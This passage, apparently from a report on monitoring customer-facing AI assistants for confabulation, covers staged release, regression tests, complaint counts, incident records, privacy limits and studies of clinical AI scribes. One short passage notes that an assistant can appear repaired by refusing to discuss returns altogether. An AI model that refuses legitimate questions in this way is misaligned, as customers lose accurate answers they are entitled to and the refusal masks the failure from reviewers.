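The next stage is limited live use. Pinterest ran its new model alongside the old one for three weeks, without acting on its decisions, before switching to it. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) recommend testing a change on a fixed set of cases and then on a small share of live traffic, perhaps 10%, and reverting automatically to the old version if quality falls. They warn that a repair that does well on the fixed cases can still do badly on unusual real documents. The warning is sensible, but the paper describes their own company's product and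 illustrates it with invented figures, so it is not evidence of how well the procedure works.

A limited release mainly reduces the harm. With the usual number of reviews, the team will still miss a one-point rise, but a severe fault will reach only a tenth of the customers and should show up quickly.

The retailer won't control every change. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe struggled to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features. If a supplier can alter a hosted model without notice, the retailer should ask the model the same set of questions every day and investigate if the answers change more than usual.

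### Repair and retest

After engineers fix a failure, they should keep the question that exposed it as a regression test and run it on every later version. Otherwise a new model or edited instructions could bring the error back without anyone noticing.

One correct answer to a question is weak evidence that engineers have fixed the problem. Suppose a team collects 40 questions on which it caught the assistant confabulating, and the assistant confabulates 30% of the time on each. If engineers change nothing and ask each question again, the assistant will pass about 28 of the 40. Asking each question ten times is much safer, since an unrepaired assistant would pass all ten tries on a given question only about 3% of the time.

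An assistant can pass every test and still have the wider failure pattern. For example, an engineer might fix the refund error by adding "refunds take 10 working days" to the assistant's instructions. The assistant would then pass the test but might keep inventing times for exchanges and repairs. To check for the pattern, the team needs new, differently worded questions that test the same suspected cause. If the assistant answers 100 varied questions of this kind without confabulating, its failure rate on such questions is probably below 3%. Engineers should not see these questions until they finish the repair.

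Reviewers can also check a repair against live answers. The gap in the returns policy caused 100 of the month's 2,000 confabulations, so even a perfect repair would lower the overall rate only from 2% to 1.9%, a change far too small to detect in the random stream. But suppose a search of the log finds 400 answers a month on that part of the policy, which means a quarter of them were confabulated before the repair. If reviewers then read 100 random new answers on the same subject and find two confabulations, the repair has clearly helped, although some of the problem remains.

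The team should also count abstentions, because an assistant can stop inventing return terms by refusing to discuss returns. That may be an improvement, but customers still need accurate answers about returns.

### User reports and incident records

Customers see every answer, so their complaints can reveal failures that both streams miss. But a customer who reads that a refund takes 5 days has no reason to complain until the sixth day. Rao and colleagues add that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, and may not report a problem if reporting is a nuisance or they don't know they can. The share of complaints that are justified is therefore a poor measure of the confabulation rate.

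Changes in the number of complaints can still be informative. If one in 50 customers who receive a confabulated answer reports it, a confabulation rate of 2% produces about 40 justified reports a month and a rate of 3% produces about 60. That difference is about two standard errors, compared with about one for 500 random reviews. But a more visible "report" button could produce the same rise, so a jump in complaints is a good reason to review more answers on the subject, not a replacement for the reviews.

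For each confirmed failure, an incident record should state what the assistant told the customer, what harm followed, which version was running, when the fault began, and how and when the team repaired it. NIST suggests tracking how often faults occur, how severe they are, and how long it takes to respond and to repair them. The most useful extra detail may be who found the failure. If customers report most of the serious failures before they turn up in the active stream, the selection rule is targeting the wrong cases. Once a failure is recorded, the team should also search the log for other customers who received the same false answer, so that the company can correct it.

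Comparing incidents between organisations is harder because public incident databases each use their own criteria and "AI incident" has no settled definition, according to the sources that Rao and colleagues reviewed. Workshop participants added that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that current monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Confabulation may be especially under-reported, because small harms spread over thousands of customers rarely make the news.

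### Privacy limits on reading logs

Reviewers can't always read the conversations they need to check. Rao and colleagues write that a company may not be able to legally share logs containing personal data without consent, and that some promises to business customers rule out sharing. Removing names isn't always enough, since times and details of activity can still identify someone. Summaries of many conversations protect people better but lose the detail reviewers need.

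These limits also make the estimate less certain. Suppose 10% of customers' conversations are off limits and reviewers find confabulation in 2% of the rest. Without further assumptions, the rate for all conversations could be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%. The true rate is unlikely to be near the upper end, but people may well discuss different and more difficult matters in private conversations. The team should report the share it couldn't read and state that its rate covers only the rest.

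Redaction can make an answer impossible to judge. If a program masks every order number, a reviewer can't tell whether the assistant gave the customer the right one. The program could check the number against the order database before masking it, and save only whether they matched. For regression tests, staff can rewrite the question with invented personal details and confirm that it still causes the failure. A company that must delete conversations after a few months can keep the labels and selection probabilities, but nobody can judge the deleted answers again under newer guidelines.

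### What is known from live use

There is little evidence on how well live monitoring works. Of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, 78 presented a method or tool. Only nine of these reported an evaluation in live use, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and 45 reported no formal evaluation. The gap is widest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources were websites for monitoring tools. Product pages rarely include careful experiments, so the counts don't show that the tools are ineffective, but buyers should test a tool on answers from their own AI systems.

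The reviewed methods were also better at detecting problems than at explaining them. Tracing a fault to its cause was the most commonly reported challenge, mentioned in 31 sources. No source monitored every part of a system, from incoming data to the effect on users, and 15 reported that correct labels arrived late or never. Rao and colleagues likewise list the lack of reliable correct answers, the difficulty of detecting drift and the burden of long-term tracking as barriers. They collected participants' concerns but did not measure how common each problem is. They also did not settle how often to monitor or how to divide the work between people and machines.

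Clinical documentation is a useful test case because doctors already review much of the output. An "ambient scribe" listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note, which the clinician is supposed to correct before signing. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians at one medical group checked a random selection of their own notes. They found infrequent hallucinations and omissions, and considered the tool safe only if someone examined every note. Random selection was a good choice, but clinicians checking their own notes could easily miss the same errors they had missed when signing.

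*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports on a trial in outpatient clinics. In a staff survey, 47% of respondents had seen hallucinations, including medications, allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had discussed. A fifth of those people, or about 9% of all respondents, said hallucinations occurred frequently. These are percentages of staff, not of notes, so someone who used the scribe 500 times and saw one hallucination counts the same as someone who saw one on the first day.

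*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* gives a more precise figure from an experiment by Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes produced with 18 configurations. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, or about 190, and judged 44% of those serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. If errors were independent, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one, but errors probably cluster, which would lower that share. Because the configurations were experimental, 1.47% isn't the hallucination rate of any scribe in daily use.

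None of these studies measured the error rate in signed notes, which matters most to patients. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of scribes in use have concentrated on time saved and clinicians' workload, while error rates come largely from validation studies. The published evidence doesn't establish that clinicians are good at finding the errors, or even that they always look for them. A clinic could estimate how many errors remain by asking a second clinician to compare a random sample of signed notes with recordings of the consultations, if patients consent. A separate active sample could concentrate on new medications and allergies, where an invented detail could do the most harm.

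### Withdrawing a system

The team should decide before launch what would make it switch off the assistant. Waiting for statistical proof is too lenient if the errors are dangerous. If the limit is a 3% confabulation rate and reviewers check 500 random answers a month, they would have to find about 24 confabulations, a rate of nearly 5%, before the month's 95% interval lay entirely above the limit. A single confirmed confabulation that could injure someone may justify acting at once, whatever the overall rate.

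If the problem is confined to warranties, the team can withdraw the assistant from those questions only, passing them to staff while it continues to answer the rest. A false alarm then does little harm, so the team can act on weaker evidence than it would need to close the whole service. Before the assistant fully resumes answering warranty questions, it should pass the regression tests and a test on new warranty questions, and then handle a small share of live ones.

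If the company retires the assistant, it should keep the incident records and regression tests, as far as privacy rules allow. The replacement will probably read the same documents and answer the same customers, so the old failures are a good place to start testing it. The old confabulation rate is much less useful for judging the new system, which needs its own baseline.
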